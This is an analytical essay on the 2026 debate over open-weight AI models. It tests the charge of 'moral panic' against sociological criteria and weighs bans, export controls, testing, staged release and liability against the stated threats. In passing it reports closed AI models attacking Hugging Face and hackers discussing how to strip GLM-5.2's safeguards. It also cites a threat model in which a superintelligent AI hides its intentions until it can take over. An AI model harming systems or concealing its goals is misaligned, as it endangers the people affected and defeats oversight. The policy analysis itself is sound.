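A company that hides its code from attackers can still hire outside auditors, pay outsiders who report flaws in the running service, and show the code to researchers under a confidentiality agreement. These checks would give attackers little help, so a company that stops all of them probably has a reason besides security. Pumfleet's announcement doesn't mention outside audits. Anthropic let reviewers from security firms check the flaws that Mythos Preview found, which is better, though Anthropic decided what they saw.

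A proposal is more credible when it would also burden the company that makes it. Amodei's mandatory tests could delay Anthropic's own models, whereas Meta's 700-million-user rule could never apply to Meta. Google and OpenAI gave up nothing by signing the July letter. Microsoft's 2002 testimony opposed a measure that only Microsoft would have had to obey, so this test is of little use in judging the testimony. Microsoft's later dealings with Russia and China are better evidence.

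A measure should also address the danger it is meant to prevent. A licence fee does nothing to stop hackers, and hiding the analytics dashboard does little. Keeping weights on a server makes misuse harder, whatever its effect on the company's income. Amodei applied this test when he objected that a ban on American businesses would not affect the people he was worried about.

A company's reasons for changing its release policy are easier to identify if the security risks and its business interests changed at different times. OpenAI moved towards openness between 2023 and 2025, while models became more capable. Meta went from a closed Muse Spark to an open one between April and October 2026, although the later version was no less capable. Both companies can reply that they had improved their tests and safeguards in the meantime. Readers can check that claim against the test results, which are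 worth reading whatever the companies' business interests.

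## Is the alarm about open AI a moral panic?

Many people who warn about open models have nothing to sell, so business interests can't explain every warning. Critics often suggest that these people are panicking. In April 2026 Lambert called the new warnings "fearmongering", and the R Street Institute later called the fear a "model panic". Sociologists have studied moral panics for more than fifty years, and their criteria can help test the charge.

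### What sociologists mean by the term

Cohen (1972), in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics*, studied the British reaction to seaside scuffles between two groups of teenagers, the Mods and the Rockers. He described how such reactions tend to develop. People come to see a group as a threat to society's values, and the press stereotypes it. Editors, bishops and politicians condemn it, and experts propose remedies. The alarm then fades, sometimes leaving a new law behind. Cohen called the supposed culprits "folk devils".

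In 1994 Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda proposed five criteria for a moral panic, which Critcher (2008), in *Moral Panic Analysis*, summarises:

- **Concern:** people worry more than before about what a group is doing.
- **Hostility:** they treat the group as an enemy of respectable society.
- **Consensus:** society, or a large part of it, agrees that the threat is serious and that the group is to blame.
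- **Disproportion:** the worry is greater than the actual harm would justify.
- **Volatility:** the alarm starts suddenly and doesn't last.

Critcher's American example is the 1980s campaign about missing children, which grew after a stranger abducted and murdered a boy in Florida in 1981. Campaigners claimed that 1.5 million American children disappeared each year, and two federal laws followed. Interest declined from 1985, as journalists attacked the exaggerated figures. The murder was real, which fits Cohen's warning that calling something a moral panic doesn't mean the problem is imaginary.

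Disproportion is the only one of the five criteria that separates a moral panic from justified alarm. Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, thinks the reaction to the attacks of 11 September 2001 met all five. Yet leading moral panic scholars declined to call it a panic at the time, partly because nobody knew how great the danger was. Rohloff (2013), in *Moral panics as civilising and decivilising processes*, uses a definition that doesn't assume an overreaction. By that definition, the alarm about open models could be both a moral panic and justified.

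Garland also distinguishes moral panics, which involve disapproval of how other people behave, from fears of material hazards such as nuclear accidents. The fear that criminals will use an open model to break into a school is mostly about a material hazard.

Research on technology panics may fit the alarm about open AI better than the idea of a moral panic does. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, begins with an American paediatrician who reported in 1941 that more than half the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. The number of radios Americans owned had grown from 6,000 in 1922 to 44 million by 1940. Orben describes a cycle in which a new technology spreads and people start to worry about it. Politicians pass the question to scientists, who start almost from scratch because they treat each technology as unlike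 the last. Before the scientists have useful answers, people start worrying about a newer technology.

Research on AI has the same trouble keeping up. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, for example, tested models from mid-2025 and appeared in 2026, when better ones were available. But radio dramas didn't become many times more powerful every year. Developers try to make each AI model more capable than the last, so a fear that was wrong about one model may be right about the next.

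### Three alarms

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue any text a user gave it. The company said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was withholding the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications" and would publish a much smaller one. It feared that people would use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale. The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an appeal to publish the model, describes a flurry of news coverage about AI research becoming "too dangerous to release".

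Many researchers disagreed with OpenAI. VentureBeat pointed out that outsiders couldn't fully check the company's results. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) made a case for release but left open whether OpenAI had been wrong.

Others followed OpenAI's example for a while. According to its six-month review, Hugging Face decided not to release the large GPT-2 model, and researchers in Seattle withheld the largest versions of GROVER, a similar model. *Release strategies and the social impacts of language models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) explains that OpenAI published GPT-2 in stages to leave time to study the risks of each size. In August 2019, two computer scientists from Brown University published their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released the original in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence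 of misuse.

The alarm of 2023 was larger. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, thousands of people, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training more powerful models for six months. They warned of propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control over AI. GPT-4 was a closed model, so fears about open release centred on Meta's Llama. Meta had offered the first version only to approved researchers, but someone leaked the weights online within about a week. In June two US senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the risk of fraud, malware and harassment. Meta still released Llama 2 in July, and protesters later gathered outside its San Francisco office.

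The laboratories did not pause. In July 2024 a US Commerce Department agency recommended that the government monitor open models but not restrict them for now. But the 2023 alarm led Britain and the United States to set up the testing institutes that now produce much of the public evidence about open models.

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, people feared that an open model with similar hacking abilities would appear before defenders had fixed their software. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 about four months later.

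| Criterion | GPT-2, 2019 | GPT-4 and Llama, 2023 | Mythos Preview, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | Press coverage, testimony in Congress | Open letter, senators' questions, protests | Urgent repairs, proposals for restrictions |
| Hostility | Little, some of it towards OpenAI for withholding the model | Some, towards Meta | Towards Chinese developers, and towards Anthropic from the other side |
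| Consensus | No | No | No |
| Disproportion | Yes, judging by what followed | Mostly, so far | Disputed |
| Volatility | Faded within a year | Faded, but left new institutions | Still strong after eight months |

None of the three alarms fits all five criteria, and none had consensus. According to Cohen, a successful panic also needs a weak enemy that is easy to denounce. More than 270 companies signed the July letter in favour of open weights, and Nvidia and Microsoft are not weak. Garland thinks that moral panics have partly given way to "culture wars", in which the accused have allies and answer back. The dispute of 2026 looks more like a culture war than a moral panic.

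### What Lambert and R Street argue

Lambert made his charge in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, within days of the Mythos announcement. He wrote that the alarms over GPT-2 and GPT-4 "came and went", and that people raising the new one were wrong to assume that the gap between open and closed models would stay the same and to use one specific danger as an argument against open models in general. He added that far fewer people could get the hardware to run such a model than could download it, though he accepted that there would still be many. He roughly estimated that running one would take about 100 high-end chips and cost around $10,000 a day.

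He qualified his charge in important ways. He called the danger to computer systems "far more tangible" than the mostly hypothetical risks discussed in 2023, and he accepted that hacking might make it morally doubtful to publish models above some level of ability. He also wrote that image models had already crossed a line, because people use them to make sexual fakes of others. Kapoor and colleagues had found considerable marginal risk there too. So the earlier alarms weren't entirely wrong, but much of the attention went to propaganda and pandemics while a less dramatic harm was already happening.

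Events have since weakened two of Lambert's reassurances. He welcomed a delay of 6 to 18 months before open models matched closed ones, but GLM-5.3 took less than five months to come close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits. Z.ai also released a smaller version that runs on much cheaper hardware, although nobody has shown that it is as good at hacking. His objection to a general ban doesn't depend on either point, because the danger of hacking doesn't justify banning models that can't hack.

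The R Street Institute dates the panic to January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and argues that every Chinese open model since then has made American policymakers more suspicious of openness itself. This part of the dispute most closely resembles Cohen's account, because a foreign start-up is easier to cast as an enemy than Microsoft. R Street rightly objects that publishing weights is an engineering and business decision that companies in any country can make.

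But R Street accepts that open models carry risks, and it gives an example that supports the alarm. Within weeks of GLM-5.2's release, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how to remove its safeguards. R Street also relies on its own alarm that American caution is "ceding ground to China", which needs evidence as much as the fear of hackers does.

### What a slogan leaves out

Alarm can lead people to choose a remedy before anyone has checked the cause. Cohen describes the reaction after two ten-year-old boys murdered two-year-old James Bulger near Liverpool in 1993. The trial judge suspected that violent films might be part of the explanation, and newspapers singled out *Child's Play 3*, which one boy's father had supposedly rented. *The Sun* staged a public burning of horror videos. Four months later, a senior police officer revealed that checks of the boys' homes and the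 rental records had found no sign that either boy had seen the film.

The day after Cal.com closed its code, Pumfleet wrote on LinkedIn that "Open source is dead", FOSS Force reported. A reader can test this slogan only after turning it into claims that could be true or false.

| Part | The claim in full | What Pumfleet offered |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Criminals will use AI to steal Cal.com's customer data | He said so in the announcement |
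| Mechanism | AI finds flaws more easily with the source code than without it | He said so, but gave no measurement |
| Comparison | Customers are safer with closed code than with open code that Cal.com scans and repairs thoroughly | Nothing |
| Remedy | Closing the code now will reduce the risk, although old copies remain public | He said it would, but not by how much |
| Beneficiary | The decision mainly helps customers, not Cal.com's sales | He named customers and didn't mention sales |

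The slogan contains none of these claims. Pumfleet presented Cal.com's choice as either keeping its code open and accepting more risk or closing it to reduce that risk. The announcement doesn't compare closing the code with keeping it open and repairing it faster, as Discourse does.

His main example was a 27-year-old flaw that AI had found in the BSD operating system. This supports the claim that AI can find old flaws in public code, but it doesn't show that closed code of the same age would have been safer.

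The slogan also generalizes from one company's problem to all open source. Garland considers this typical of moral panics, in which people treat one disturbing case as a symptom of something much wider. Pumfleet's argument might be right for a small company with few outside reviewers but wrong for Firefox.

The usual reply to Cal.com's decision to hide its code has a similar gap. FOSS Force dismissed the decision as "security through obscurity" without considering how much it would slow attackers.

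Warnings about "dangerous Chinese models" are just as hard to test until the speaker says whether the danger is a backdoor, a criminal's use of the model or lost sales for American companies. They can also distract from other dangers. In July, while officials in Washington were discussing Kimi K3, Hugging Face was recovering from an attack by closed American models.

### When "panic" is the slogan

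People can also use the word "panic" to avoid looking at evidence. Garland notes that the people who are alarmed almost never use the label themselves, and that it has become a standard way for outsiders to dismiss a concern. As an example of how this can go wrong, he cites Philip Jenkins, a scholar who had spent a decade exposing exaggerated fears. Jenkins set out to show that fears about child pornography on the internet were also exaggerated, but he found so much of it that he wrote a book calling for more public concern.

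The false alarms of 2019 and 2023, including the one about GPT-2, are a reason to put less trust in the people who raised them, but they aren't evidence about what a new model can do. A warning from someone who warns about every model conveys almost nothing, so test results are a better guide. In Anthropic's test, GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits.

An alarm can also fade without having been false. Critcher lists several reasons panics end, including that a newer problem replaces them, critics discredit the claims, or people's countermeasures reduce the problem. If Mozilla and others repair enough software, the Mythos alarm may later look exaggerated because people acted on it.

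Garland calls the opposite of panic "denial", meaning too little reaction to a real problem. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a February 2026 post, makes a complaint of this kind. It supports open source and opposes regulating it today, but points out that Dario Amodei's essay of nearly 20,000 words on the dangers of AI never mentions open models. Most of the defences in Amodei's essay, such as filters and refusing service to bad actors, don't work on a downloaded copy.

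The author had also asked Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* forecast, why it left out open models. Kokotajlo replied that by 2028 far more powerful closed systems would probably discover any terrorists who were using an open one. The author objects that this would require worldwide surveillance, which the forecast doesn't mention and which governments could hardly set up in time.

Few people openly ask for a ban on open weights, which also weakens the charge of panic. Scott Alexander, whose essay on openness prompted Ilya Sutskever's January 2016 email, looked for people leading a campaign for a ban in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026). He found that some Trump administration officials were hostile to open weights but hadn't explicitly asked for a full ban. Most AI safety organisations had stayed quietly neutral. A few had proposed rules that open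 models couldn't meet, but they described this as collateral damage.

Alexander found Anthropic's position ambiguous. The company supports open models that lack dangerous capabilities, but the industry expected open models to be dangerously good at hacking within a year. A conditional policy can therefore have much the same effect as a ban on the best open models.

### Waiting for the first serious harm

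Alexander expects open weights won't last, but he argues against trying to ban them now. He thinks the public resents paying to prevent a disaster, then demands drastic action once a small one happens. He gives the September 11 attacks, Covid-19 and the Hugging Face break-in as examples. He concludes that people who worry about AI should save their political influence for dangers where the first warning would come too late.

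He puts a hostile takeover by superintelligent AI in that category, because such a system would hide its intentions until it was ready. He doesn't include hacking, because although criminals might do billions of dollars of damage with open models, he expects the government to step in long before the internet collapses. Defenders may also cope, and he thinks supporters of open models should have the chance to prove it, since open weights let people own their AI instead of depending on a company's permission.

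Biological attacks are a harder case for Alexander's argument. He notes that the median biological attack by a non-state group on Wikipedia's list killed no one. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack should come first and alarm everyone. He says the strongest objection is that attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may try one between those two stages.

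The chance of avoiding an attempted attack depends on how fast effectiveness grows, as an example with invented numbers shows. Going from twice as effective to about a thousand times takes nine doublings. If each doubling takes four months, all nine take three years. If someone attempts an attack once every two years on average, the chance that nobody tries in that time is about 22% (e^−1.5). If each doubling takes two months, all nine take 18 months and the chance rises to 47%. Alexander expects AI to make attempts more frequent too. If they become four times as frequent, the chance falls from 47% to 5%.

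Even if an attack does serve as a warning, it may not be a small one. With doublings every two months, an attack that comes a year into the interval would already be 128 times as effective as one without AI. A ban after that attack would stop new releases, but nobody could recall the models people had already downloaded. For hacking, the damage from those models should shrink as people repair their software, but a pandemic could kill many people before a vaccine was ready.

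Waiting also works only if people recognise the warning, and investigators may never learn that an attacker used a private copy of a model. Nobody has publicly shown that an open model was responsible for the break-ins at 395 organisations in August or the suspected theft from Binance in October, though these might look like the first harms Alexander had in mind. By late November, officials were considering only a disclosure rule.

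The effects of a ban might also be hard to undo. Lambert argues that a country that bans open models would probably lose its influence over the technology for good, because another country would become the centre of development. That seems too strong, since a government can repeal a ban, but researchers and companies that had moved abroad might not come back.

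## Which restrictions would address the stated threats?

A ban on American companies using Chinese open models would do little to stop criminals from using them. Dario Amodei made this point in July 2026, in a statement denying that Anthropic had ever asked for such a ban. That autumn, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks within days, using a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, according to press accounts cited in a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China. An American rule on business use would not have affected that attacker. DeepSeek also sells access to models it hosts, so the attacker may not have needed downloaded weights.

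A ban would affect companies like AT&T. American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate* reports that open models, some of them Chinese, handle about a quarter of AT&T's AI work, and that the company expects that share to reach 80%.

A ban is better suited to two other threats, backdoors and dependence on a foreign supplier. The two committees compare Chinese models with the cheap network equipment that Huawei and ZTE sold to mostly small, rural American phone companies. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees expect models to be harder to remove, because companies adapt them, rename them and build them into other products. But a company that loses its supplier can keep running the weights it has, so this dependence is milder than relying on a closed foreign service.

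### Amodei's three measures

Amodei proposed three other measures. The first is to stop selling China advanced chips and the machines that make them, and to crack down on smuggling. This fits his main fear that an authoritarian state will build more powerful AI than the United States has. More computing power generally produces a better model, and China can make few advanced chips itself. Amodei adds that chip controls would slow the training of models that American law can't reach, some of which criminals might later download. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, expects such controls to delay China but not to secure a lasting American lead.

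His second measure is action against large-scale distillation, which lets a developer build a better model than its chips would otherwise allow. Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier, but not past it. Closed providers can do much to prevent it without a new law. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes the defences that Anthropic announced in October. Customers can no longer edit a conversation's history to extract the model's reasoning, and a detection system looks for bulk copying. Anthropic said it had banned tens of thousands of accounts and cut the amount of reasoning that copiers could extract by 90 to 99%, but admitted that the measures cost it revenue and could disrupt honest customers. The measures don't affect models that are already public, or skills that a developer teaches its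 model through practice, as Z.ai did with hacking.

Only the third measure, mandatory testing before release, is aimed directly at misuse. It would cover all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and exempt weaker ones such as those from start-ups and universities. Amodei says testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation is possible because biological weapons threaten China too. Without that cooperation, American developers would have to test their models while criminals downloaded untested ones from elsewhere.

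The table matches these and other proposals to threats.

| Measure | Threat it fits best | Who would have to obey | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on business use | Backdoors and dependence | Law-abiding American companies | Criminals and foreign users |
| Licences for developers | Misuse | Developers within the government's reach | Foreign developers |
| Mandatory testing | Misuse | The same developers | Dangers that the tests miss |
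| Staged release | Misuse that defenders can prepare for | The developer | Defenders who need longer |
| Duties on hosting platforms | Misuse by people who rent or download from large sites | Hosting companies | Private copies |
| Export controls on weights | Foreign access to closed models | Developers and anyone who sends weights abroad | Published weights |
| Export controls on chips | A rival state's power | Chip sellers and data centres | Models that already exist |
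| Action against distillation | Cheap copying of closed models | Copiers, and closed providers' customers | Skills learned without copying |
| Liability | Careless release | People and companies that courts can reach | Anonymous or foreign culprits |

### Where export controls can still work

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks after a developer publishes weights, "but only at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a step that people can't easily avoid and that a government can control. The weights stop being a chokepoint once the developer publishes them, because anyone can then copy them.

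American rule-makers had already accepted this limit. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. *The Open Weight Paradox* points out that the rule exempted published weights. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May. The June 2026 order that interrupted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also applied to closed models. Just Security argues that extending export controls to open models would force developers to check every user's identity, which would end open access while doing little about domestic misuse.

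Restricting access to chips is more promising, because a developer needs them to train its next model and a host needs them to run a large one for many customers. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced American chips. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that overseas data centres serving companies in China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must now identify who is using their machines. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil will also need more licences, because the department sees a higher risk of diversion there. The rule could slow the development of the next Chinese model, but it won't affect a criminal who runs an existing small model on hardware bought in a shop.

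The Entity List is a weaker tool against open models than the July proposals implied. Listing a company restricts what others may export to it and may deter customers, but doesn't stop people from downloading what it has published. Z.ai was already on the list, under the name Zhipu, when Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 model to investigate the break-in Hugging Face had suffered.

### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

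Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. It first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then opened access more widely through its own servers, and published the weights last. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the policy of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models and have set no end date for this requirement.

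Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws and was surprised that it also more than doubled its predecessor's score at building exploits, which was not a goal of the training. The company made these gains by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, without changing the design or training a new model from scratch. A developer therefore can't rely on plans made before training, and a regulator that reviews only new models would miss changes like this.

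How much protection two weeks gave depends on how quickly people install fixes. If the same share of the remaining organisations installed a fix each day, and half had done so after 87 days (the median for flaws already under attack), about 11% would be done after two weeks and 90% after about 289 days. Both figures assume that the fix is ready on the first day.

A delay also gives people time to object before the decision becomes irreversible. On 17 August Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned that open models with hacking skills close to those of the best models would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". No American official had the power to stop the release, but the Chinese government did, because it has legal and other means of preventing Chinese companies from publishing weights (Webster 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*).

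Staged release protects people only if a bad result at one stage can cancel the next. Tse and colleagues, three of whom work for Z.ai, write that the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. But Z.ai had already set an approximate release date, and it hasn't shown what result would have made it withhold them.

### Can an open model pass a test written for closed ones?

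Ben Brooks, a writer on AI policy, argues in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that licensing, export controls and uncertain liability all favour closed developers. Unlike an open developer, a company that keeps its weights can monitor users, suspend accounts and show a regulator that it has done so. Many proposals exempt small or cheap models, which Brooks says creates a "regulatory cliff" near the frontier, where open developers suddenly face duties they have no clear way to meet.

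Brooks would permit powerful open models by default, and restrict one only when it poses an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures can't reduce. Those measures need not involve the model. For example, banks can block suspicious payments, and companies that make DNA to order can check what customers are buying. His August 2025 claim that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages became harder to defend a year later, when GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits.

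Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that open and closed models should be treated equally. It calls a ban on open models a terrible idea, but says that both kinds of model pose foreseeable risks in ordinary use, so the developers of both should have to reduce those risks to an acceptable level.

Whether it is fair to apply the same test to open and closed models depends on what the rule requires. Suppose a model without refusals can help with 60% of the dangerous tasks in a test, and the rule allows a product to help with no more than 5%. A closed provider whose safeguards block 95% of the requests passes, because its product helps with only 3% of the tasks. An open developer with the same model fails, because users can remove the refusals. A weaker model that can help with only 4% of the tasks passes whether it is open or closed.

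If the rule instead required every developer to monitor its users and close abusers' accounts, the weaker open model would also fail, even though it is harmless enough to pass the first test. Brooks's objection is convincing against this kind of rule but less so against the first, because the two products differ in what a criminal can get from them. The comparison is fair only if testers try as hard to get past the closed model's safeguards as they do to remove the open model's refusals.

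Brooks himself accepts a requirement for outside evaluation before release. The developer would share the findings with government testers and write down why it decided to publish. This would be less restrictive than a licence, since the government would learn about any dangers but the developer would not need its approval to release.

The computer scientist David Krueger told Canadian legislators that present tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe" (quoted in Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). A rule that demanded proof of safety would therefore forbid every capable open model. Zhang proposes that developers state beforehand which attackers a test represents, including the attackers' technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. OpenAI, for instance, assumed an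 attacker with at least $1 million to spend on computing when it tested gpt-oss. A developer that assumed a budget of $200 might pass a model that OpenAI's method would fail.

A licensing system might also face a constitutional challenge in the United States. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. In a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court ruled that a censor had to decide quickly, justify any refusal and allow prompt court review. Similar rules for weights would stop an agency from blocking a model indefinitely by never finishing its review.

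### Hosts and courts

Once weights are public, the companies that distribute and run them are among the few that can still restrict their use. Tse and colleagues suggest that platforms such as Hugging Face and its Chinese counterpart, ModelScope, check customers' identities and monitor use. Platforms could also take down copies with the safeguards removed. This would make them harder to find, though people could still share them elsewhere. The original developer's restrictions tend to disappear when someone uploads an altered version under a new name.

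Liability could reward careful developers, but Tse and colleagues say that nobody has settled who is responsible when someone alters an open model to do harm. If the original developer were fully liable, it could owe potentially unlimited damages for the actions of people it can't observe. If only the person who altered the model were liable, victims would often have nobody to sue, because that person may be anonymous. A court could instead base the developer's liability on whether it skipped tests that a careful company would have run. This approach would affect American developers far more than Chinese ones, from whom an American victim might struggle to collect anything.

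### The rules as they stand

More than two years after the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised monitoring open models rather than restricting them, the United States still had no general restriction on the use of Chinese models. Stan (2026) reported in June, in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, that a panel of officials had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but that the administration was holding off to avoid friction with Beijing. Zhou found in mid-October that the administration had listed no company for distillation. The disclosure rule that officials were discussing in November was still a proposal in early December.

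Congress was considering limits on the government's own purchases. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software that relies on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would apply a similar ban to the Defense Department, covering models from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot, Alibaba and others, as well as models fine-tuned or distilled from theirs. These proposals fit the fear of backdoors well, since a government can reasonably be more cautious with its own systems than it requires private companies to be. But an honest contractor may not know which model a product it bought uses.

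Three broader bills on advanced AI had also reached Congress by 4 December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Because they deal with advanced models generally, their effect on open weights would depend largely on when the government could act:

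- The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. For an open model, that is the last moment at which a refusal can work.
- The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The version introduced in July let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development or deployment, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. A suspension after publication could end official downloads but not recall existing copies.
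- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see a model before anyone published it. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. That fits the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models better than it fits a criminal's deliberate use of a download.

None of the three is law, and none could easily stop a company in Beijing from publishing weights.

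The European Union's AI Act already regulates open models. It exempts them from some requirements, but not if they pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of such models must evaluate them, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, whether or not they publish the weights. A company that alters a model enough to significantly change its abilities or risks can become responsible for it as a provider.

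The amount of computing used to train a model is an imperfect guide to its danger. As a rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per active parameter for each token. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, but only 40 billion are active at a time, so a model of that design would cross the European threshold after about 42 trillion tokens. A smaller model trained specifically to hack might never cross it. European regulators can also designate a model based on its abilities, which lets them address such cases.

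China's policy is less settled than its companies' many open releases suggest. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and for making AI secure and controllable. Webster concludes that the government wants both and hasn't decided how to balance them. He doubts that fear of dissidents will lead the government to stop open releases, because it already monitors the internet closely, but he thinks a growing risk of cyberattacks on Chinese interests might.

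Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect a three-level system in which Chinese companies could release basic models freely, would need a security review for frontier models, and would have to keep the most sensitive ones inside China. Uren also reported in July that Beijing seemed to be weighing export restrictions on open weights. Such a system would do more than any American ban to keep the most capable Chinese models from criminals abroad, which would address Amodei's fear of misuse. It would not address his main fear, because the Chinese state would still have the models.

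### Scrutiny that rises with capability

In 2026, Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, published a framework with Z.ai that would tie scrutiny of an open model to its ability. Tse and colleagues compare the model with the best closed ones. A model that exceeds them would get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release. A model that equals them would go through standard tests, and one well below them would need only a simplified evaluation.

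The developer would then put the model in a green, yellow or red zone. It could publish a green model in full. It would release a yellow model in stages or only to vetted users, and suspend the release of a red one. The developer would have to assess the most dangerous version of the model that a well-funded attacker could make, and test again after any important change in training. The retesting rule would have applied to GLM-5.3, although Z.ai had only fine-tuned an older model.

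The decision would also depend on who could use the model and how well society could withstand the harm. A hacking model might be rated red while millions of machines are unpatched, and yellow once people have patched them. This approach focuses on when to release a model, which suits software better than biology.

The framework is voluntary, and one of the companies it would govern helped write it. It recommends an overall judgement rather than a threshold for each factor, which gives a developer eager to publish its model wide discretion to approve it.

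Measuring models against the closed frontier could also relax scrutiny of models that are still dangerous. An open model that was better at hacking than Mythos Preview would have received the heaviest scrutiny in April 2026. Two years later, if closed models keep improving, the same model might be far below the frontier and get only a simplified evaluation, even though it would be just as able to break into a hospital that had not updated its machines. Tse and colleagues partly anticipate this by asking developers to review the combined effect of many releases and by setting fixed limits for the worst dangers. A regulator using their framework would need to give those limits priority over the comparison with closed models.
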